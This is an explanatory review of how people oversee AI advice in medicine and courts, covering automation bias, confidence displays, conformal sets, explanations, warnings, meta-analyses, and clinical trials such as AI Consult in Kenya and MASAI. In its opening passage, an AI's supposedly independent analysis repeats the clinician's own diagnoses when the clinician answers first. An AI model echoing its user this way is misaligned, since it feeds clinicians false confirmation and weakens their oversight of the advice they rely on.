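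The clinician's answer also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A clinician may take the agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly repeated the clinician's own answer. Designers can avoid this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer, and hiding that analysis until the clinician has finished.

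### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score should help reviewers decide which advice to check if it is higher for right advice than for wrong advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much this difference matters. Its 110 participants watched short animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. In each of 100 rounds, they answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, had a chance to change their answer, and then learned the right one.

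| AI accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI was wrong equally often in the top four rows, so the improvement must come from participants choosing better when to follow it. At an AUROC of 0.99, participants answered 78% of questions correctly and the AI 66%. Out of every 100 questions, participants must therefore have correctly answered at least 12 of the 34 that the AI got wrong, a catch rate of at least 35%. Someone who followed the AI whenever it was right and otherwise kept their first answer would have scored about 84%, if their mistakes were independent of the AI's. So participants used most of the information in the scores.

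In the bottom row, an AI that was 11 points less accurate helped people just as much, because they could tell which of its answers to ignore. An organisation buying an AI system for people to use should therefore compare systems on discrimination as well as accuracy.

But an AUROC of 0.99 is much better than real systems usually achieve. In Saka's main comparison on human rights cases, AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.85. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.76, Li and Steyvers' participants did only two points better than with useless scores. The participants also got immediate feedback, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn the correct diagnosis.

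Buçinca and colleagues also tested a confidence display. When the AI was unsure, some participants saw its confidence alongside the explanation. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Showing a set of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives reviewers another sign of uncertainty by showing them a set of possible answers, with one answer when the model is fairly sure and several when it isn't. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that compared these sets with no help and with a list of the model's three most likely answers. The sets and the lists contained the right answer about equally often. The 450 participants identified objects in difficult photographs, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to.

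People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with fixed lists. The benefit was greatest when the set contained just one answer, so conformal sets seem to help mainly by showing people when they can accept the model's answer.

Synergy, where people with the sets do better than either people or the model alone, occurred only with the photographs. People were already better than the model at identifying objects, and the sets improved their performance further. On the other two tasks, people with the sets did better than people without help but worse than the model alone. The model's first choice was right for 67% of the comments, eight percentage points more than people achieved with the sets.

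It is less clear how the sets affect people when the advice is wrong. If a set leaves out the right answer, people can answer correctly only by choosing something outside it. Participants chose from the conformal set 92–99% of the time, almost exactly as often as it contained the right answer. These similar rates don't show that their trust was well judged, because they may have chosen outside the set when it contained the right answer and from it when it didn't. For some kinds of object that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with the sets than without them.

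In later experiments, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that sets help some groups of cases more than others. The usual remedy, adjusting the sets until they contain the right answer equally often for every group, made the inequality worse. To reach the same coverage in a group where the model is less accurate, the software has to add more answers to each set, and people do worse with longer sets. The researchers recommend making the sets equally long on average in every group instead. For example, if a hospital's model is less accurate on scans of older patients, equalizing coverage could mean that those patients benefit less.

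*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not fully defined, even in theory, and that the advantage of sets over other ways of showing uncertainty is unclear. The photograph, comment and name tasks can't settle whether sets have an advantage over a single answer with a confidence score, because no participants saw one. Medical sets can also contain distracting options. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that sets for images of cervical cells reliably covered the true class but often included unlikely classes too.

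### Explaining the advice

Explanations should help reviewers find errors by letting them check the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others got GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

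Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7 points more accurate than those who got a plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice suggest otherwise:

| Form of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
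|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

(The ranges cover answers with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, "followed" means giving the diagnosis at the top.)

Radiologists followed correct AI advice more often when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a plain answer, but they followed wrong advice about as often. The reasoning appears to have reduced under-reliance without helping radiologists detect errors. That is useful, but it would do little for a hospital that mainly wants to stop AI mistakes.

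Some of the 12 points may also have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a plain answer. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. It still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right. The result is augmentation without synergy, because GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

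The list did badly even though doctors draw up similar lists of alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The comparison isn't exact, because the three forms of advice were not all wrong on the same cases, and step-by-step reasoning was wrong on only four.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no effect of explanation format on diagnostic accuracy. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with an AI's explanations shown as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. They chose from three options and were right more than 95% of the time, which left little room for any format to improve accuracy. The doctors always had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help.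 Format did affect how much they trusted the AI, and they trusted it most with highlighted text.

Explanations may help people catch errors only when checking the answer takes less effort than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under this condition. For example, if an AI system reports a fracture and marks the bone, the radiologist has one place to look, but if it reports no fracture, the radiologist has to search the whole film regardless of the explanation.

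Making advice easy to check isn't always enough, though. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the advice was wrong, the list left out the most important ingredient, and participants could have noticed this by looking at the photograph. Without forcing, they still picked the right ingredient on only 8% of those meals.

### Warning lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning that shows reviewers which advice to doubt. The participants were 72 physicians with AI training. In the team's earlier trial, flawed ChatGPT recommendations had lowered the scores of similar physicians. Each participant assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations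 for three of the cases.

One group of physicians also got two nudges. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. The second was a case-specific accuracy rating, shown with a traffic light and based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

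If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. But green lights may also have encouraged physicians to accept good advice, and the overall difference doesn't show how much of the gain came from each effect. Being warier of all advice would have done little harm in this experiment, because half of the advice was wrong. In a clinic where only 5% of advice is wrong, a warning that just made doctors warier could do more harm than good.

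The traffic light is a verification layer made of three model judges, and testing it with planted errors may overstate how well it works. The judges are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself than one that a researcher wrote into its answer, since different models often choose the same wrong answer. If the judges share ChatGPT's mistake, the light could be green, and a doctor who had doubts about the answer might drop them.

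Reviewers also have to know what a warning means. In the heart-sound experiment, the mismatch between sound and picture was meant as an extra sign that the system had failed. But nobody had told the participants to treat it as one, and most kept working as before.

### A second voice

An AI system can also criticise the reviewer's reasoning. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the system listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and commented on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Clinicians could then question the system.

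Among clinicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterward in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point, while more than half of the rises were by two or more. Consulting the AI therefore helped on average, though some patients would have been better off if their doctor had not done so.

Goh and colleagues had earlier found almost no gain from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases, and Everett and colleagues credit their own system's collaborative design for the difference. But every clinician in the Everett trial received a full analysis from a carefully instructed model, while the physicians in the Goh trial wrote their own prompts. No group in the Everett trial got the analysis without the critique, so the critique may have added nothing. A third of the clinicians who answered first wrote nothing to the AI beyond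 the required input, yet all of them changed some answers.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This might help if people can judge an argument about a scan more easily than they can find the flaw in a reading themselves. But if the original advice is correct 95% of the time, one of the models must argue against correct advice in 19 debates out of 20. A persuasive model could cause many false overrides. An experiment in which half of the answers are wrong would hide most of this harm.

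### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tell the screener that the threat was fictional. A hospital could similarly plant wrong AI advice and intercept any that a reviewer misses. This would make errors seem more common, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect.

Signal detection theory shows what this might achieve. Take the invented reviewer from the earlier example, who makes as few errors as possible given how often the advice seems to be wrong. The real advice is wrong on 50 cases in 1,000:

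| Planted errors per 1,000 real cases | Advice that is wrong, including planted errors | Catch rate | Real errors corrected | New errors on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 11% | 6 | 3 |
| 56 | 10% | 24% | 12 | 13 |
| 188 | 20% | 43% | 22 | 45 |

Planting errors in the AI's advice helps this reviewer catch more mistakes, but only by making the reviewer more suspicious of all advice, and false overrides soon outnumber the corrections. Planting errors is worthwhile only where a missed error does much more harm than a false override, as in cancer screening.

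Planted errors would help more if they also restored reviewers' lost attention, because the catch rate could then rise without more false overrides. A hospital could check whether this was happening by measuring the catch rate and the false override rate on real cases, with and without planted errors. Counting only the planted errors that staff caught would not show whether their attention had improved.

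Planted errors test only the reviewer. To detect an AI malfunction like the one in the heart-sound experiment, a hospital could regularly run recordings with known diagnoses through the system. Ten recordings would have been enough to reveal the drop from 90% to 50%, since a system that is 96% accurate would very rarely get five of them wrong. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect such failures, because they can monitor large numbers of cases.

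### The remedies side by side

All of these experiments took place outside working practice, so the last column rates the evidence for an effect under test conditions:

| Remedy | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first and other forcing | More errors caught in the meal task (27% right, up from 8%); no benefit with heart sounds | Probably used slightly less | Moderate, but results conflict |
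| AI confidence scores | At least 35% of errors caught when the scores were almost perfect; little gain with realistic ones | Unclear | One experiment with volunteers |
| Conformal sets | Unclear; people rarely choose outside the set | Used more, especially when the set has one answer | Good for volunteers on simple tasks; untested here on experts |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Followed about as often as a plain answer | Followed more | One experiment with radiologists, few wrong answers |
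| List of possible diagnoses | Followed much more often | Followed slightly less | Same experiment |
| Traffic lights and benchmark accuracy | Unclear; overall score rose by 7.6 points | Unclear | One trial with planted errors |
| AI critique of the reviewer's answer | Unclear; more scores rose than fell | Unclear | Weak, because no group had the advice without the critique |
| Planted errors | Should raise the catch rate | Should cause more false overrides unless attention improves | Theory only |

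## Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

One experiment tests one AI system on one task with one group of people, so its result may not hold elsewhere. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and identify what it varies with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have done this twice for people working with AI, in 2024 and October 2026. Both times, they found augmentation on average but not synergy.

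### What the effect sizes mean

Some experiments measure the share of right answers, others the error in a price estimate or a mark out of ten. To combine them, both meta-analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

(Analysts also apply a correction for small samples.)

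Suppose radiologists average 70 points on a test without AI and 75 with it, the AI alone scores 80, and the standard deviation is 10. Augmentation is measured against people alone, so g is (75 − 70) ÷ 10, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average radiologist with AI does better than about 69% of radiologists without it. Synergy is measured against whichever does better alone, people or AI. Here that is the AI, so g is (75 − 80) ÷ 10, or −0.5.

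If the standard deviation were 20, the same five points would give a g of only 0.25. So a hospital can't convert a published g into a number of errors without knowing how much scores vary on its own task.

### The two averages

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, of which 171 come with a measure of the AI alone |
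| g against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| g against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the combination. Their update, *AutoAnalysis*, does not require experiments to measure the AI alone. Its augmentation figure rests on 451 experiments, but its synergy figure rests on only 54 of them, which may differ systematically from the rest.

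The gain over people alone is probably somewhat overstated. In both analyses, gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The synergy results showed no significant sign of this pattern. But when the team removed eight unusual experiments from the 2026 synergy analysis, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

### When combinations gain and when they lose

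Both analyses also looked for moderators, features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects:

| Moderator | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Who is better alone | Synergy of 0.46 when people were better, −0.54 when the AI was | More augmentation when the AI was better |
| Type of task | Synergy of −0.27 for choosing between options, 0.19 for creating content | AI ahead of people on decisions, about level on creation |
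| Division of labour | Too few experiments to tell | More augmentation and more synergy |
| Explanations | No significant effect | More augmentation |

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the relative ability of the person and the AI had the clearest effect. When the AI was better, its advice still helped people a lot (an effect size of 0.74 compared with people alone), but the combination performed well below the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so when the AI was better, the weaker decision-maker usually chose how much to rely on it.

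The update casts some doubt on how dependable synergy from strong reviewers is, despite the 2024 figure of 0.46. When people outperform the AI, augmentation and synergy both compare the combination with people alone. In the generative AI experiments that allow this check, combinations beat people by a wide margin only when the AI was the stronger party.

The 2024 gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was significant. High-stakes advice mostly concerns decisions, so the figure for decisions is more relevant here.

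In a division of labour, people and AI handle different parts of the task. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The update's more favourable result gives some indirect support to routing, which divides whole cases between software and people.

None of these patterns shows that changing the feature would change the result. Nobody randomly assigned experiments to have explanations or a division of labour, and such features tend to occur together. For example, experiments that divide the work might also use more skilled participants or easier tasks. The team tested each moderator separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and calls the 2026 results exploratory. An experiment that varies explanations directly, as Spitzer and colleagues' did with radiologists, is a better guide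 to their effect than either meta-analysis.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute the 2024 result partly to how researchers design experiments. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without telling them whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

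Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. Average synergy was 0.30 (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) with explanations alone. This is plausible, because people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to distrust. But the 0.30 estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same.

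Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI could achieve together. They may be right, but experiments without feedback are also closer to much high-stakes work, where people learn the right answer months later or never. A hospital that wanted the benefit of feedback would have to supply it itself, for example by having radiologists practise with the AI on old films with confirmed diagnoses.

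Human–AI combinations do better when people and AI make their judgements separately and software merges them. Berger and colleagues describe synergy as well documented in this setup. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved accuracy, because people and AI made systematically different errors. The shortfall in the meta-analyses may therefore come more from how people use advice they have seen than from a lack of useful differences between people and AI.

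### How far the averages apply

The results vary widely between experiments. About 98% of the variation in the 2024 synergy analysis, and about 94% in the update, reflected real differences between results rather than sampling error. The confidence interval around an average measures uncertainty about that average, not the range of effects that different organisations might see.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies comparing clinicians with and without language models. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians with a model did 4.9 percentage points better on average, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 9.1. The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new setting would fall, ran from −32 to 41. It was bound to be wide with only two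 studies, but it means that a clinic can't rely on getting the average gain.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2024 averages describe mostly older and often simple systems. The update found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, which answers much of this objection. It still lags behind current models because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

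The update also covers far more than high-stakes decisions. Its search started partly from reviews of education, programming and creative work, and it pooled gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. An experiment in which AI helps students write faster is weak evidence of whether a judge would notice a wrong risk score.

AI agents did most of the work for the update. OpenAI models screened 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. An Anthropic model then rechecked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all papers. The two companies' models may also misread a paper in the same way. The team also checked 30 papers per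 stage, which it describes as a sanity check. The best reassurance is that the 2024 analysis, for which people collected the data, points in the same direction.

The largest gap in this evidence for layered oversight is that the experiments almost never test all the layers together. Most pair a person with one AI system's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) did not record whether an experiment used a verification layer or a confidence-based routing rule, so their averages can't show what adding either one would do.

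### Healthcare studies and what they measure

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Their scoping review maps the research without estimating an average effect. They classed 121 of the studies (86%) as reporting positive findings.

This looks much more favorable than the meta-analyses, largely because of what the studies measured. A study could count as positive because staff worked faster or accepted the system. Only 86 of the 140 studies compared people with and without AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies among those 86, 36 also measured the AI alone. The other 31 could not have shown whether people using AI did worse than the AI alone.

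Few studies measured the effects on patients. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four judged success by clinical outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis. Strong and colleagues point out that better detection may not help patients if staffing, referral rules or access to treatment stay the same. For example, finding one more nodule on a scan does the patient little good if nobody arranges the follow-up.

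The findings of a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies are closer to those of the meta-analyses. According to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the combination rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Everett and colleagues' trial also favoured early advice, but an average gain can hide more mistakes on cases where the advice is wrong.

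### Is "the better of the two" a fair standard?

Some researchers conclude from these results that human review will often make medical decisions worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an August article in the medical journal JAMA by Emanuel and colleagues, who cite the 106 experiments. They think AI alone will probably soon outperform AI-assisted physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. epocrates notes that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulations, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The meta-analyses support the claim that if an AI is better than physicians, giving physicians the final say tends to lose some of its advantage. They don't establish that the AI is better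 with real patients.

An organisation often can't tell in advance which party is better, and it can confirm synergy only afterwards, as Ferrario and colleagues noted. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations also tend to overestimate the systems they already have. In this invented example, a hospital doesn't know whether its model will work well on its scanner, and considers both possibilities equally likely:

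| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suits the scanner | 92% right | 85% right | 88% right |
| Model doesn't suit it | 78% right | 85% right | 84% right |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 86% |

The combination fails the test for synergy in both situations, but it is the best choice for a hospital that doesn't know which one it is in. This argument for keeping the radiologist weakens as the hospital becomes more certain of its situation. A test on 400 films with known diagnoses would usually be enough to distinguish 92% from 85%.

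Average accuracy also treats every error alike. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* includes an objection to an early draft of the 2024 paper, in which a reviewer argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare but serious errors. The journal's editor asked the team to address this. Suppose a severe error costs 100 and a minor one costs 1:

| Per 1,000 cases | Severe errors | Minor errors | Total cost |
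|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 45 | 545 |
| AI with a reviewer | 2 | 68 | 268 |

The reviewer adds 20 errors overall but halves the total harm. In the published paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including for this reason and suggest measures that weight errors by the harm they cause. But the benefit remains hypothetical without evidence that reviewers catch the severe errors, and the low-prevalence effect is a reason to doubt that they will catch many if such errors are rare.

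Synergy can also be too easy a standard. If people are right 52% of the time, the AI 55% and the two together 58%, the combination achieves synergy but still gets 42% of cases wrong. Ferrario and colleagues add that the usual yes-or-no test doesn't measure the size of the gain, the time and effort it takes, or whether some groups of patients end up worse off. They would treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, alongside checks such as whether its performance holds up after the AI is updated.

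Accountability is a reason to involve a person even if doing so makes decisions somewhat less accurate. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot bear responsibility", and a defendant or patient may reasonably want a decision from someone who has to answer for it. Thirteen of the papers in Strong and colleagues' review held that the clinician remains responsible. Two others pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision. A clinician with three minutes per case and no control over the alert threshold can be blamed for an error they had little chance to prevent.

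## Randomised trials in clinics and courts

Several large trials have tested AI advice on real patients and defendants, but they placed the AI at different points in the decision. In one arrangement, the AI checks a person's work. For example, after a clinician records a diagnosis, software raises an alert if something looks wrong. In another, the AI gives its advice first and a person reviews it. AI can also route cases so that some get more human attention than others.

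A trial in which software catches doctors' mistakes is not evidence that doctors can catch the software's mistakes. If alert software misses a clinician's error, the patient is no worse off than without the software, unless the clinician has come to rely on the alerts. But when a machine gives advice first and the advice is wrong, the patient depends on a person noticing.

### Alerts for clinicians in Kenya

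Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks their work. Each time an officer finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to the language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still reject the advice.

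*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much depended on the details of this design. In an earlier version, officers had to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Red alerts for incomplete histories were so frequent in testing that Penda had to set a more lenient threshold.

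Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the notes for errors:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Investigations | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Together, the two columns imply treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it. Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts, as the share of visits whose first result was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

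However, a doctor rating notes can't tell whether a clinician forgot to ask a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. History-taking errors fell most, as one would expect if part of the gain was better record-keeping. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, another reason to want a separate trial.

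### Better notes, similar outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that trial in the same network, with an almost identical tool, and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of family doctors then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

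The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. But treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the AI group had lower odds of treatment failure (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), though this difference could be due to chance.

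The two figures can point in different directions because the groups' patients came from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
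| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because more of its patients went to clinic A, where failure is common. Adjusting for clinic accounts for this by comparing patients within the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues' model also allowed for differences between officers, so one officer with many failures could not dominate the result.

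The adjusted ratio is the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In a further analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it seems because this kind of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer sick patients

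Most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. Suppose that AI Consult reduces treatment errors from 55% of visits to 48%, and that an error triples the chance of treatment failure, from 1% to 3%. Failures would then fall only from 21.0 to 19.6 per 1,000 patients. A trial would need more than 300,000 patients to detect that difference reliably. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Even detecting a 23% fall, in line with the adjusted ratio, would have required about 39,000 patients under their assumptions about how similar one officer's patients are to each other.

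Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. An officer who detects high blood pressure today may prevent a stroke in ten years.

Another reason is that officers often didn't follow the alerts' recommendations. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases, which leaves 716 unjustified responses. Even if those included all 195 full acceptances, at least 521 of the 805 partial or complete rejections were unjustified. Laboratory experiments rarely show as much under-reliance as these officers showed in ordinary work.

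The notes may also have improved more than the care. AI Consult let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the panel may have been partly rating the model's wording. The trial found little change in the specific kinds of care it measured. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group got correct antibiotic treatment, and officers with the tool were no better at detecting high blood pressure or malnutrition. These comparisons involved few patients or rare diagnoses, so they don't rule out modest gains.

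The control group was also a demanding comparison, because Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from the first version of AI Consult, which Penda had offered since February 2024. Clinics with weaker supervision might gain more from the alerts, or their staff might ignore them more often.

The trial found no sign that the tool was unsafe, but it recorded only 33 hospital admissions and deaths, too few to detect a rare harm. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, less than the estimated $0.15 saved on antibiotics, but the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and running the system. These results make a reasonable case for continuing to use AI Consult while researchers collect better evidence.

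### One radiologist or two

In breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used an AI score to decide whether a mammogram needed both. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious features. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, unlike under the routing rules that let software decide cases alone when its confidence is high.

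The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, and Sánchez summarises the earlier analyses of detection and workload:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
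| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

False positives did not rise. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had one.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because screening could detect more harmless tumours while still missing dangerous ones. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than a set margin, here 20%. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just inside the margin, so an increase of more than 20% is unlikely, but the trial doesn't show that interval cancers fell.

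Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Sensitivity can rise even if interval cancers stay the same, because extra detections add to both the top and bottom of the fraction. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, most of the other 1.2 were probably cancers that a later screening round would have found, or cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

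The trial is still the best evidence that a layered arrangement can work in practice. The arrangement replaced many second readings, and the remaining readers found more cancers with no more false alarms. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from routing and how much from the help with detection, because the women in the AI group got both. It also doesn't support having no radiologist read low-scoring mammograms.

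Updating the software also changes which mammograms get a second reader under MASAI's rule. In a comparison on stored mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of those cancers would have had only one reader under the rule.

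### Did specialists copy the chatbot?

PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. After about nine exchanges over three and a half minutes, it writes a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist reads the report, then checks it when examining the patient.

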